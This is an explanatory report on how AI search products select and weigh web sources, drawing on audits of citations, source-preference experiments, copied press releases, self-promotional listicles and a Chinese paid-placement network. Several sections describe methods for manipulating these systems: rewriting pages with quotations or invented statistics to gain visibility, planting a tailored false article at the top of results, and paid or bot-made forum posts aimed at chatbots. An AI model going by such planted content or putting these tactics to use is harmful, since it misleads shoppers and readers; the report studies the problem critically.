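The 25 sites that the products cited most often supplied only 2.9% of the flagged pages. Most of the 1,754 sites with a flagged page had just one, so blocking a short list of sites would remove few of these pages. One of the larger contributors, with 28 pages, was factually.co, which states on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard" and describes itself as an AI-powered research tool.

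Pangram also flagged pages on earth.gov and on the U.S. National Institutes of Health's archive of medical papers, where authors may have used AI to polish their English. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check the accuracy of the flagged pages. They also did not run the same questions through an ordinary search engine, so their audit can't establish whether AI search products favour AI-generated pages or find them because they are common on the web. The researchers looked through 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that the publisher had used AI and found none, so readers would struggle to spot such pages even if they clicked.

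### The kinds of site each product prefers

AI search products can cite very different sites for the same question. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 factual questions from real Google users through several systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with web search and a Perplexity system that combined Perplexity's search with a Grok model from xAI. They then sorted the cited websites by type.

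| Type of site | Google results | AI Overviews | GPT-4o mini | Perplexity with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Video and streaming | 3.3% | 3.7% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Encyclopedias and reference | 11.0% | 10.3% | 27.3% | 13.1% |
| News | 1.7% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 0.4% |
| Government and institutions | 7.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Other .org sites | 10.9% | 11.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
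| Everything else | 51.0% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 55.8% |

Google's products regularly cite discussion sites, while GPT-4o mini relies on encyclopedias and news. Perplexity's zero for social media excludes video, which the researchers counted separately, and Perplexity cited YouTube for 38.1% of the questions. The "everything else" row is the largest, with roughly half of the sites in every column, but it is the least informative because shops, manufacturers and commercial blogs would fall under it.

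*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Google with four AI systems on 1,000 requests for rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones or the best credit cards. On average, the share of domains that appeared in both an AI system's citations and Google's top ten, out of all the different domains in the two lists, ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity. In more than half of its answers, GPT-4o cited no site from Google's top ten. A high Google ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will appear in a chatbot's recommendations, and companies with low rankings may still appear.

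For a separate set of 300 questions about consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues sorted the cited sites into company websites, independent media and social platforms. Google's results were 26% company websites, 41% independent media and 34% social platforms. The AI systems cited social platforms far less. Claude took 65% of its citations from independent media and only 1% from social platforms, while Gemini split almost all of its citations equally between independent media and company websites.

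The sources that AI systems cited depended heavily on what the person wanted. When the question compared products, as in "Best budget noise-canceling headphones under $200", independent media supplied 59–86% of citations. When the person was ready to buy, company websites supplied 52–68%. Citing company websites is partly reasonable, since someone who wants to know where to buy headphones needs a shop. It becomes a problem if the answer also repeats the shop's claims about how good the headphones are.

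"Independent media" is a generous label. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the sites and gave forbes.com as an example of the group. The label separates magazines from manufacturers, but it doesn't indicate whether a magazine tested the products it recommends or earns a commission on each sale. Many of the pages counted as independent media could therefore be thin "best of" lists.

Some good sources are missing from Gemini's citations because their owners have opted out. Google lets websites block Google-Extended, which controls whether Google may use their pages to train Gemini and ground its answers. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 popular publishers that appeared regularly in Google's results and overviews but never in Gemini's citations. All of them block Google-Extended. They include Reuters, the BBC, *Nature* and Consumer Reports, which tests household products in its own laboratories.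 Manufacturers have good reason to leave their pages open, so publishers' attempts to protect their work may lead Gemini to rely more on sellers.

Blocking Google-Extended isn't supposed to affect AI Overviews, which can still use pages from sites that block it. Even so, these sites appeared less often among the overviews' citations than in ordinary search results. The researchers call this surprising and do not establish a cause.

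Gemini and AI Overviews also cited government and educational sites less often than ordinary search did. For questions about politicians, Gemini relied more on Fandom, a network of fan-run wikis, and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's language model writes.

Studies disagree about whether AI search favours popular websites. Grossman and colleagues found that the 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of ordinary results, 36.5% of overview citations and 27.9% of Gemini's. Aral and colleagues, who used a different popularity list, found that overviews linked to the top 1,000 more often than ordinary search did. Popularity is also a poor guide to quality, since Facebook is among the most visited sites and a small laboratory with excellent data may have hardly any visitors.

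These comparisons go out of date quickly. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested, and the links change even without a new model. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, only 18% of the AI Overviews' sources were the same, compared with 45% of ordinary search results.

### Differences between subjects

The subject of a question affects the quality of the sources at least as much as the choice of product does. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the sites cited in overviews had an average PC1 score of 0.769 for science, 0.737 for health, 0.619 for shopping, 0.586 for cars, and 0.536 for beauty and fashion. Scores for ordinary search results fell in much the same way, from 0.633 for science to 0.461 for beauty and fashion, so the AI summaries aren't the only cause of the drop. The beauty figure is based on only 21 scored pages.

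User-generated content follows a similar pattern, making up 10.7% of the citations in health overviews, 25.9% in shopping and 28.9% in beauty and fashion. People discuss make-up and cars on social platforms, so answers on these subjects rely more on posts that could be owners' honest reports or paid promotion.

Even the reassuring result for health depends on the measure and the product. Across the four chatbots that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested, health had the highest share of AI-generated pages. Pangram flagged 16.3% of the pages cited for health questions as AI-generated, compared with 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. The totals include pages whose text the researchers could not extract, so these shares are on the low side.

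About 12% of the chatbots' answers to health questions had no citations, twice the rate for politics. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI overviews about Covid showed references only 50% of the time, compared with 92% for other subjects. The share of Covid searches that produced an overview rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025.

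## How the model weighs the pages it reads

In a basic system, the language model receives the question and the retrieved text. As it writes the answer, it interprets the pages, selects which to follow where they conflict and determines how much of each to use. No separate step checks whether the pages are reliable.

The model receives a page's title, address and text or an extract, which may include a date. It rarely has information about who owns the site, whether someone paid for the article or how often the publisher has been wrong. Its training data may have included a lot about Reuters or Amazon, which it can draw on when it recognises the address, but for an unfamiliar review site it has little information beyond the words on the page.

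The answer can depend on a page's relevance and credibility, and on how many other pages make the same claim. But a dozen shops may repeat a purifier manufacturer's claim only because they copied its page.

### Relevance and scientific references

An early experiment pitted relevance against the signs of credibility that people look for. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used GPT-4 to write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on both sides and took the most relevant passage from each, up to 512 tokens long. They then gave a model one passage arguing for "yes" and one for "no", and told it to answer using only that text. Each passage faced at least five opponents, in both orders, and received a score:

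win rate = contests in which the model gave the passage's answer ÷ all of the passage's contests

The researchers then had another language model edit the "yes" passages and ran the contests again. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a passage. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or adopting a neutral tone made no difference or lowered the win rate. Two other edits raised the win rate, although they gave no one a better reason to believe the passage. Opening with a sentence stating that the passage was about the question raised it substantially, and adding more of the question's words also helped.

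Ignoring a reference isn't entirely a fault, since the models couldn't open it and anyone can add one to a page. The models also weren't given web addresses or dates, so they could not have favoured a medical journal over a blog. All of them are now several generations old, and GPT-4 was already a partial exception. Passages that closely resembled the question won much more often in the other models, but GPT-4 did not show this strong link.

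### Statistics, quotations and a bigger share of the answer

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced generative engine optimization, measured how rewriting a web page changed its share of an AI-generated answer. For each of about 1,000 test questions, GPT-3.5 wrote an answer with citations from the top five Google results. The researchers then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

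The researchers measured a page's visibility by counting the words in the sentences that cited it, with later sentences counting for less. If a sentence cited several pages, they split its words equally among those pages. The scores for all the pages in an answer add up to 100, so a typical page in an answer that cites five gets about 20. They also tried some of the edits on Perplexity.

| Change to the page | Visibility with GPT-3.5 | Visibility on Perplexity |
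|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 24.1 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | 29.1 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| More fluent wording | 24.7 | – |
| Sources cited | 24.6 | – |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 | – |
| More of the question's words | 17.7 | 21.9 |

In a test with GPT-3.5, adding quotations to a page raised its visibility by about 8 points, or 41% of the starting value. Marketers often shorten this to "GEO increases visibility by 40%". The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) rejects that claim because the figure is the largest relative gain on one measure in one set-up. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, add that most academic tests of GEO, including this one, start with the page already in the model's input. On the open web, quotations can help only if the page first reaches that input.

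When one page gains visibility in an answer, another loses it. When Aggarwal and colleagues added source citations to all five pages at once, the fifth-ranked page's visibility rose by 115% and the first-ranked page's fell by 30%.

Repeating the question's words helped in Wan and colleagues' experiment but hurt in this one, probably because the two teams measured different things. A passage stuffed with search terms might sway the model's answer to a yes-or-no question but contain few sentences worth using in a longer answer.

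The gains did not depend on whether the added material was true. In one published example, the rewriting model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into an article about robots and jobs. The example gives no source for the figure, yet the article's visibility rose by 65.5%. Invented measurements could therefore get a seller more space in an answer, just as real ones might for a laboratory.

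### Links that shaped the answer and links that didn't

An AI search product may cite a page for a passing detail and take most of its answer from another. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, call the choice of a page as a source "citation selection", and its contribution to the answer's content "citation absorption". They analysed answers to 602 prompts from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI products, and gave each cited page they could download an influence score from 0 to 1:

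influence = 0.20 × repeat citations + 0.15 × early position + 0.20 × share of paragraphs + 0.25 × word similarity + 0.20 × shared phrases

Each part also ranges from 0 to 1. The part for repeat citations reaches its maximum at three, word similarity gives more weight to rare words, and shared phrases are two or three words long.

Suppose an answer about purifiers cites a laboratory's review three times, first a tenth of the way through, and the review supports half of the answer's paragraphs. If the review has a word similarity of 0.6 and a phrase overlap of 0.2, it scores 0.20 + 0.135 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.04, or about 0.63. A shop page cited once near the end, in one of six paragraphs, with a word similarity of 0.1 and no shared phrases, scores about 0.14. Both appear as links, and a simple count of cited sources would give them equal weight.

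| Product | Average citations per prompt | Average influence of a cited page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.88 | 0.271 |
| Google's AI products | 12.06 | 0.058 |
| Perplexity | 16.35 | 0.065 |

ChatGPT cited the fewest pages, but its answers resembled the pages they cited much more closely than the other two products' answers did. Part of the gap may exist because an answer with 16 links divides its paragraphs among more pages. The researchers also warn that their software may have read the three products' answers differently.

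The most influential quarter of pages averaged 1,943 words, compared with 170 for the least influential quarter. Pages with numbers or statistics had an average influence score of 0.117, against 0.073 for those without, which fits Aggarwal and colleagues' results. Pages arranged as questions and answers, as GEO advice often recommends, scored no higher than others (0.095 against 0.101). Zhang and colleagues didn't edit any pages, so they can't tell whether statistics increase a page's influence or just tend to appear on better pages. Their score also measures how closely a page resembles the answer, not whether the page shaped it. If two pages carry the same press release, both will resemble an answer that drew on only one of them.

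Researchers can also see many of the pages that ChatGPT retrieves but doesn't cite. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracted these pages from data that ChatGPT's servers send during a search. GPT-5.5 in its fast "Instant" mode retrieved about 23 main pages per answer and cited between six and seven. GPT-5.4 in its slower "Thinking" mode retrieved about 74 and cited eight, although the paper tested it on fewer questions.

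For GPT-5.5, 16.9% of extracts from cited pages were at least 500 characters long, compared with 1.9% of those from uncited pages. A long extract may give the model more to use, but Jiang and colleagues caution that length could also reflect the type of site or its place in the results. Pages higher in the results were also more likely to be cited, though ChatGPT still cited 19% of those beyond position 15.

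The pages GPT-5.5 retrieved also varied between runs. When the researchers asked it each question 20 times, 44.5% of the pages it retrieved for a typical question appeared in only one run.

### Names that carry weight

Models do respond to a publisher's identity when they can see it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 openly available models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. One table might give a person's nationality according to a civil registry, and another might give a different nationality according to a social media user. The researchers measured how far the labels shifted the model's choice:

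source preference = probability of answer A with labels − probability of answer A without labels

If the labels raise the probability of the registry's answer from 50% to 60%, the preference is 10 percentage points. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

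This order is often sensible, but the newspapers and the facts were both fictional. The researchers had made up the newspapers' names from templates such as "The [place] Herald", so the models were responding to a name that sounded like a newspaper's, which a website set up last week can also have.

With real websites, a model can also draw on what it learned about them in training. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers, along with live search results. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are much newer than those in most experiments of this kind. The researchers identified the sites each model favoured among items that met the same requirements, then swapped the site names on pairs of items without changing the titles or descriptions. In shopping, GPT-5.6 Luna chose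 an item 27 percentage points more often under a favoured site's name than under a disfavoured one's. The difference was 38.5 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 64.7 for the older Llama 4 Maverick.

The models' preference for certain sites could outweigh how well an item matched the requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model picked only one. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, models typically picked the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, they picked the worse item 2% of the time.

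Missing information was one cause of the models' preference for certain shops. When a description gave no price, models sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by saying it was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both items weakened the preference in all five models tested this way. Training can also create such a preference. The researchers invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on examples in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop in 70–75% of cases where the two products were equally good.

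Newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also reports strong preferences, particularly in large models, and finds that different models tend to favour the same sources. So if one AI product passes over a small shop, most others may too. A model can also favour a well-known shop without checking its claims.

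### A false page at the top

One bad page can mislead even a capable model that has plenty of good evidence. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional versions of the web, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, and wrote 587 questions about them. Because the subjects were invented, the models had to rely on what they found. They could search and open articles almost without limit. In half of the runs, the researchers put one false article, written for the question being asked, at the top of the first search results.

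When a false article was present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 searches and page readings per question with the false article, barely more than the 6.45 without it, and its stated confidence stayed high. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, although this was a small test in only one of the fictional webs.

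The article's position may not have caused the drop, because the article was also closely tailored to the question and full of invented studies and statistics, and Shah and Ozgur did not test it lower in the results. Order does affect models' choices in other experiments, so Schuster and colleagues presented every conflict in both orders, and Song and colleagues rotated their results through every position. How much harm a false page does at position one compared with position six is still unknown.

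### Copies that look like confirmation

Agreement between pages is good evidence only if their authors reached their conclusions independently. Schuster and colleagues found that the models they tested responded far more to repeated text than to an extra supporter. They gave the models conflicting answers from a government agency and social media users. When two users gave the same answer in separate tables, the models switched from the agency's answer to the users' answer, an average shift of 34 percentage points. Repeating one user's table, with no second user, shifted them almost as far (30 points), while naming both users above a single table shifted them only 6 points.

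Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a similar test with news reports. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, showed models one or more reports of each claim from invented outlets, and asked whether the claim was true. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
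|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smallest models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies of a report as confirmation, and telling them about the shared source made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually believed a single report, so copies could do little to raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in some respects. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with copies, which could be chance, and it rejected every claim when a note disclosed the common source. But it also rejected true claims that came with the note, so it seems to have treated the note as a general warning instead of counting the copies as one report. Without a note, it accepted every claim backed by three differently worded reports. Google has since released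 newer models, which may behave differently.

A model's training offers some protection against false claims. When Metales and colleagues used false versions of well-known facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of them with no reports and 16% with three copies. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, acceptance rose from 6% to 31%. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that fabricated evidence made models more likely to believe misinformation and in one case changed GPT-5's recommendation. A newly released purifier is a harder case than a well-known fact, because the model may have no information about it except what is on the pages.

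Copying is common in ordinary news. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues' software matched 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the genuine matches they examined involved news agency stories, licensed articles or newspapers with the same owner, and a few came from press releases. In a separate test, the software recognised 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

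Adding a second model to check the evidence may not solve the problem. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that read the same feed. The groups accepted rumours more than half the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their reports.

### Eight pages and one press release

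Suppose someone asks whether the fictional BreezeOne purifier is quiet enough for a bedroom, and the system retrieves eight pages:

| Page | What it reports | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Local news site | 19 decibels | Manufacturer's press release |
| Business news site | 19 decibels | Same press release |
| Trade magazine, in its own words | 19 decibels | Same press release |
| Shop listing | 19 decibels | Same press release |
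| "Best purifiers" list | 19 decibels | Same press release |
| Testing laboratory | 31 decibels | Its own measurement |
| Consumer magazine | 30 decibels | Its own measurement |
| Forum post | A hum that keeps the owner awake | The owner's experience |

The purifier is quiet according to five pages and not quiet according to three. But the five pages all repeat one press release, so if each independent source is counted once, the result is three to one against the purifier being quiet.

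In a simple example, the odds that the purifier is quiet start out even. If each independent report is twice as likely to appear when its claim is true as when it is false, each report in favour doubles the odds and each report against halves them.

Counting pages: 2⁵ ÷ 2³ = 32 ÷ 8 = 4 to 1 in favour, or 80%

Counting origins: 2¹ ÷ 2³ = 2 ÷ 8 = 1 to 4, or 20%

A language model may not do this calculation, but its answer can go wrong in the same way. If it treats the pages as independent, it might write, "Several sources put the BreezeOne at 19 decibels, quiet enough for most bedrooms." If it accounts for their common origin, it might write, "The manufacturer gives a figure of 19 decibels, but two independent tests measured about 30, and one owner finds the hum too loud to sleep beside." Checking the first answer's figure against the linked pages would not reveal that the model had counted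 one claim five times.

Giving each independent source an equal vote is a simplification. A laboratory with a sound meter deserves more weight than an anonymous post, and a news site that checked the figure before reprinting it would add some evidence. The pages that contradict the claim need the same scrutiny. If the consumer magazine had borrowed the laboratory's measurement, only two independent sources would count against the claim, and the probability that the purifier is quiet would rise from 20% to 33%.

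The model may have no way to tell which pages share an origin. The trade magazine's version has few sentences in common with the press release, and the shop listing may not mention the release. Even if the two news sites wrote "according to the company", a short extract could include the 19-decibel figure but leave out those words.

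## How marketing pages reach the answer

Questions about what to buy are the most exposed to marketing, because sellers write many of the pages that answer them directly. A laboratory has to buy a dozen air purifiers and run them for weeks before it can publish a comparison, but a manufacturer can write "The 10 Best Air Purifiers" in an afternoon and put its own machine first. The manufacturer can also leave its page open to every crawler, whereas Consumer Reports keeps its test results out of Gemini's answers.

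Independent testing sites also need visitors, since a site like HouseFresh earns its commission only when readers click through to a shop. HouseFresh used estimates from the SEO tool Ahrefs to calculate that 79% of 507 web publishers lost search traffic from Google between June 2023 and June 2025. It blames Google's ranking changes and AI summaries. With fewer visitors, publishers have less money to buy machines to test.

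According to the SEO consultant Lily Ray in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, until recently few companies published pages answering "what is the best brand for X?", because most were uncomfortable showing human readers anything so biased. That left a data void around some very valuable questions. Thousands of companies wrote such pages once word spread that they influenced chatbots.

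Better sources sometimes exist, but search doesn't always find them. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to recommend local services in the 100 largest U.S. metropolitan areas. With web search on, 36% of its citations for nursing homes went to government sources, compared with 0.3% for doctors, although Medicare publishes data on both. Search still improved the recommendations overall. The share of recommended doctors who matched a real doctor in the right city was 11% without search and 64% with it. Search also reduced the share of recommended financial advisory firms with misconduct disclosures to below the average for all registered firms.

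### One list, from publication to recommendation

A listicle is an article built around a numbered list. *Explaining listicles* (Rijo, 2026) notes that readers can tell from the number in the headline how long the article will take. In a self-promotional listicle, a company publishes a "best of" ranking with its own product at or near the top.

In June 2026, The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* reported that Shopify, which sells software for running online shops, had at least 60 ranked lists on its blog that all put Shopify first. The project-management company ClickUp had published nearly 300 self-promotional lists, and the design platform Figma had published at least six. When the reporter, Will Oremus, asked ChatGPT for the "best way to set up an online storefront", the chatbot named Shopify first and cited Shopify's own rankings.

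One of those lists, "10 Best Ecommerce Platforms for Small Business in 2026", is on Shopify's blog. Anyone who opens it there can see who published it and give less weight to the first-place ranking. Readers who look around the blog will also find dozens of other lists with the same winner.

The page's title closely matches what a shop owner might ask, which helps it rank. The search engine retrieves the page without the other 59 lists, which were the best evidence that Shopify would come first whatever the category.

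The software may then pass on only a few hundred words. Shopify's name probably remains in the web address, but the logo and page design disappear, and any sentence saying that the publisher sells one of the products may disappear too.

Next, the model combines the extract with text from other pages. If three independent reviews recommend Shopify, the company's own list can look like a fourth. The model might write that Shopify is "a top choice for small businesses", and only the link would show that Shopify supplied part of the evidence.

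The wording of the answer can make it even harder to see that a claim came from the seller. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to three AI search products, three times each. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers where it recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. A company's praise for itself can therefore sound to the shopper like a neutral adviser's opinion.

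The Atlantic's example doesn't prove that Shopify's lists caused the recommendation. Shopify is a leading company in its field, so ChatGPT could have named it based on training data or independent reviews.

### How often the lists appear, and whom they help

The largest count of self-promotional listicles comes from Peec AI, which sells AI search analytics to marketing teams. Its study, *Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026), tracked 232,000 citations of about 13,000 listicles from December 2025 to February 2026 by putting a fixed set of questions about software to six AI search products. About 11% of the citations went to lists that recommended the publisher's own product. The rate was 10.4% for Perplexity, 10.3% for AI Mode and 3.6% for ChatGPT.

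The sample appears to have contained only listicles, so the share among all citations was probably lower. Wells flagged a list when the website's name matched a product it recommended, as when zapier.com recommends Zapier. This method counts lists where a company recommends its own product, even in fifth place, but misses lists where a company paid another site for the top spot.

Google's AI Overviews can cite a company's self-promotional list without recommending the company. Ray collected AI Overviews for 100 queries such as "best help desk software" on three dates between April and June 2026, using Claude to extract the answers and sources from Ahrefs' data. Eighty of the queries produced an overview. Those overviews cited 323 self-promotional lists but left the publisher out of the recommendations in 224 cases (69%). In the help-desk example, Google cited lists from the software companies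 Pylon and Crisp but recommended three rivals that appeared on both lists, Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout.

Ray believes Google has separated the pages it cites from the companies it recommends, and now favours brands that many other sites mention. Google seems to have acted against some of these publishers in ordinary search. Ray examined more than 40 sites that began losing search traffic around 20 January 2026. Many had published hundreds of self-promotional lists, but most had also used other dubious tactics, such as mass-producing pages with AI, so the lists may not have caused the losses. Wells's data, which cover the weeks before and after that date, show no clear, lasting fall in AI citations.

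Repetition could also explain Ray's result. Suppose an overview draws on lists from four small companies, each of which ranks itself first, followed by the same three market leaders. Each leader gets four mentions and each small company gets one. A model that favours repeated names would leave out all four small companies, even without detecting that the lists were self-promotion.

Ray's measurements began in April, so they can't show whether Google left these companies out less often before then. It is also unclear how many of them Google would have recommended if they hadn't published a list. For an obscure company, even a 31% chance of a recommendation might be worth the effort of publishing one.

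AI search may favour well-known companies. For "best project management software", Google cited lists from four lesser-known companies but recommended four better-known ones, including ClickUp. Fame can also count for more than quality in restaurant recommendations. The restaurants recommended in Ibrahim and Zaki's audit had three to five times as many reviews as a typical restaurant, but ratings at most a tenth of a star higher.

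Leaving a self-promoting company out of an answer doesn't make the answer independent. If Google relies on Pylon's page for a statement about Help Scout, the shopper is reading one seller's description of another.

### Affiliate rankings and paid mentions

Many rankings come from publishers who don't sell the products but earn a commission when readers buy them through affiliate links. The commission alone doesn't make a page unreliable, since HouseFresh earns one too and tests the machines it reviews.

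Other publishers show little sign of testing the products they recommend. In February 2024, HouseFresh found *Better Homes & Gardens* at the top of Google's results for "best air purifier for pets". The magazine claimed to have tested 67 purifiers in its laboratory, but its house-cleaning section had 40 "best of" pages and no in-depth product reviews. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Choice on the Internet — and Now the AI Era* repeats HouseFresh's broader accusation that many publishers simply paraphrase marketing copy and Amazon listings.

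According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), some defunct publications have sold outside businesses access to their websites, and those businesses fill the sites with affiliate product rankings. A site's old reputation for news or weather then helps a page about air purifiers rank in search results.

In its 2025 test of AI Overviews, HouseFresh classed 38.6% of the sources as product listings or publicity, including sponsored reviews and coverage of sales on large media sites. The summaries sounded like sales copy even for air purifiers that reputable testers had panned, including one that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had called the worst it had ever tested.

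Paid mentions on forums hide the seller's involvement. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* described complaints from moderators of a Reddit forum on "biohacking" (do-it-yourself attempts to improve the body) that companies selling peptides and hormone therapy were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. According to 404 Media, firms that do this kind of marketing routinely use bots, fake accounts and paid users because popular AI products cite Reddit so often. One firm, RedRover, advertises "an army of agents publishing blog content & reddit posts".

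Moderators can remove such posts, but HouseFresh repeats allegations by Reddit users that spammers bought moderator accounts or positions in large forums, including ones about mattresses and supplements. The claims remain unproven, and the users have since deleted the latest update to their investigation.

The company behind the AI product can also earn commissions. Shopify pays the makers of AI shopping agents 0.3% of the value of orders for promoted products, and stores can add more, according to *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent* (Manic, 2026). At the basic rate, the sale of a $200 purifier would earn the AI company 60 cents. The sum is small, but it gives the company an interest in the sale even if every page it retrieves is honest.

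### The GEO industry

A growing industry sells help with appearing in AI answers. Fortune (2026) describes companies "panicking" about whether AI shopping agents will recommend them, and new firms offering to fix the problem. Wen and colleagues studied the websites and blogs of four such firms: Profound, Goodie, AirOps and AthenaHQ. The firms repeatedly put the same questions to AI search products and record which brands appear and which sites the answers cite. They then use language models to write content for many versions of a question, and publish it on the client's website and outside platforms that the products often cite, such as Reddit.

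Wen and colleagues divide this content into two parts. A "retrieval booster" resembles the questions people are likely to ask, which helps the software find the page. A "ranking shifter" is meant to move the product higher in the answer once the model has the page. Most academic experiments test only the ranking shifter.

### 466,357 articles on three Chinese platforms

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one GEO operation from the accounts that publish its articles to the AI answers that cite them. They began by paying a vendor for two articles about a company they had invented. The articles appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts text, and 360kuai, a content platform run by the Chinese search company Qihoo 360. The two accounts that published them were the only ones the researchers knew for certain carried paid articles.

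A language model read the titles of each account's other articles and listed the brands they seemed to promote. The researchers searched Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao for the more distinctive names, which led them to more accounts. They counted a recently active account as part of the network if it met at least one of these conditions:

- It promoted two or more clients.
- It used the same title as another account for the same client, or a very similar one.
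- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

The researchers then searched the newly accepted accounts for more brand names and repeated the process. This produced a network of 3,755 accounts. They collected articles from about half of them and excluded genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts with 466,357 "placements", articles they judged to be paid promotion.

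Most of this is inference, because the researchers had no payment records beyond their own purchase. Only 11% of the placements named an identified client in the title, so the researchers classified the rest using the titles' wording, a text classifier and each account's history. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles. In a separate check of 72 accounts, the rule for identifying network accounts accepted 65, of which 60 belonged to the network. The other five were ordinary accounts, and the sample contained only seven of those. The totals may include some ordinary accounts and omit network accounts that the searches never reached.

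The accounts' behaviour is hard to explain without coordination. The median Bilibili account had nine followers, and 68% of the main group there had published a promotion as their first article. One title template, a top ten of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times across 215 accounts. Of the Bilibili promotions that reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title, 49% did so within an hour.

Ordinary goods and services, such as face masks, exam courses and bicycles, made up 96% of the promotions for lesser-known brands. On the main Bilibili accounts, listicles grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese AI products added web search. The format changed again after a national television broadcast exposed the practice in March 2026. Titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as buyers' questions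 became more common. A filter that looked only for "top 10" headlines would now miss most of these articles.

### How much of the network reached AI answers

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine AI search products for recommendations in nine categories that the network targeted, such as liver supplements and road bikes. The answers cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. The researchers used three standards to decide which pages to count as the network's. The strict standard included only pages written by the network's accounts. The extended standard added pages elsewhere with a title or byline that matched one of the network's. The broad standard also added any page that named the client.

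| Product | Strict | Extended | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine products | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The broad figures include genuine news and reviews about the clients, so 20% is an upper limit. The strict figures miss copies on other websites. Wenxin has the highest share partly because it often cites Baijiahao, which Baidu also owns. ChatGPT's only link to the network was that some of the pages it cited named a client.

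None of these percentages applies to AI search in general, because the researchers chose questions in Chinese that the network was trying to influence. They also tested older models of ChatGPT and Gemini through the APIs that developers use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that, for the same question, ChatGPT's website and its API had on average only 12% of their cited domains in common.

### Why the naming rate doesn't measure the effect

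Tang and colleagues then examined 14 other clients with long-running campaigns. They asked one question about each client's category and recorded whether the answer named the client or a leading competitor. Across 334 answers from eight products, clients appeared in 52% and leading competitors in 68%.

The 52% result doesn't establish that the articles worked, although it sounds good for little-known brands. Some clients also had genuine coverage, and others may have appeared in a model's training data. The questions imitated the titles of the clients' own articles, which could have made a mention more likely. Most importantly, the researchers could not measure how often the same brands would have appeared without the campaign.

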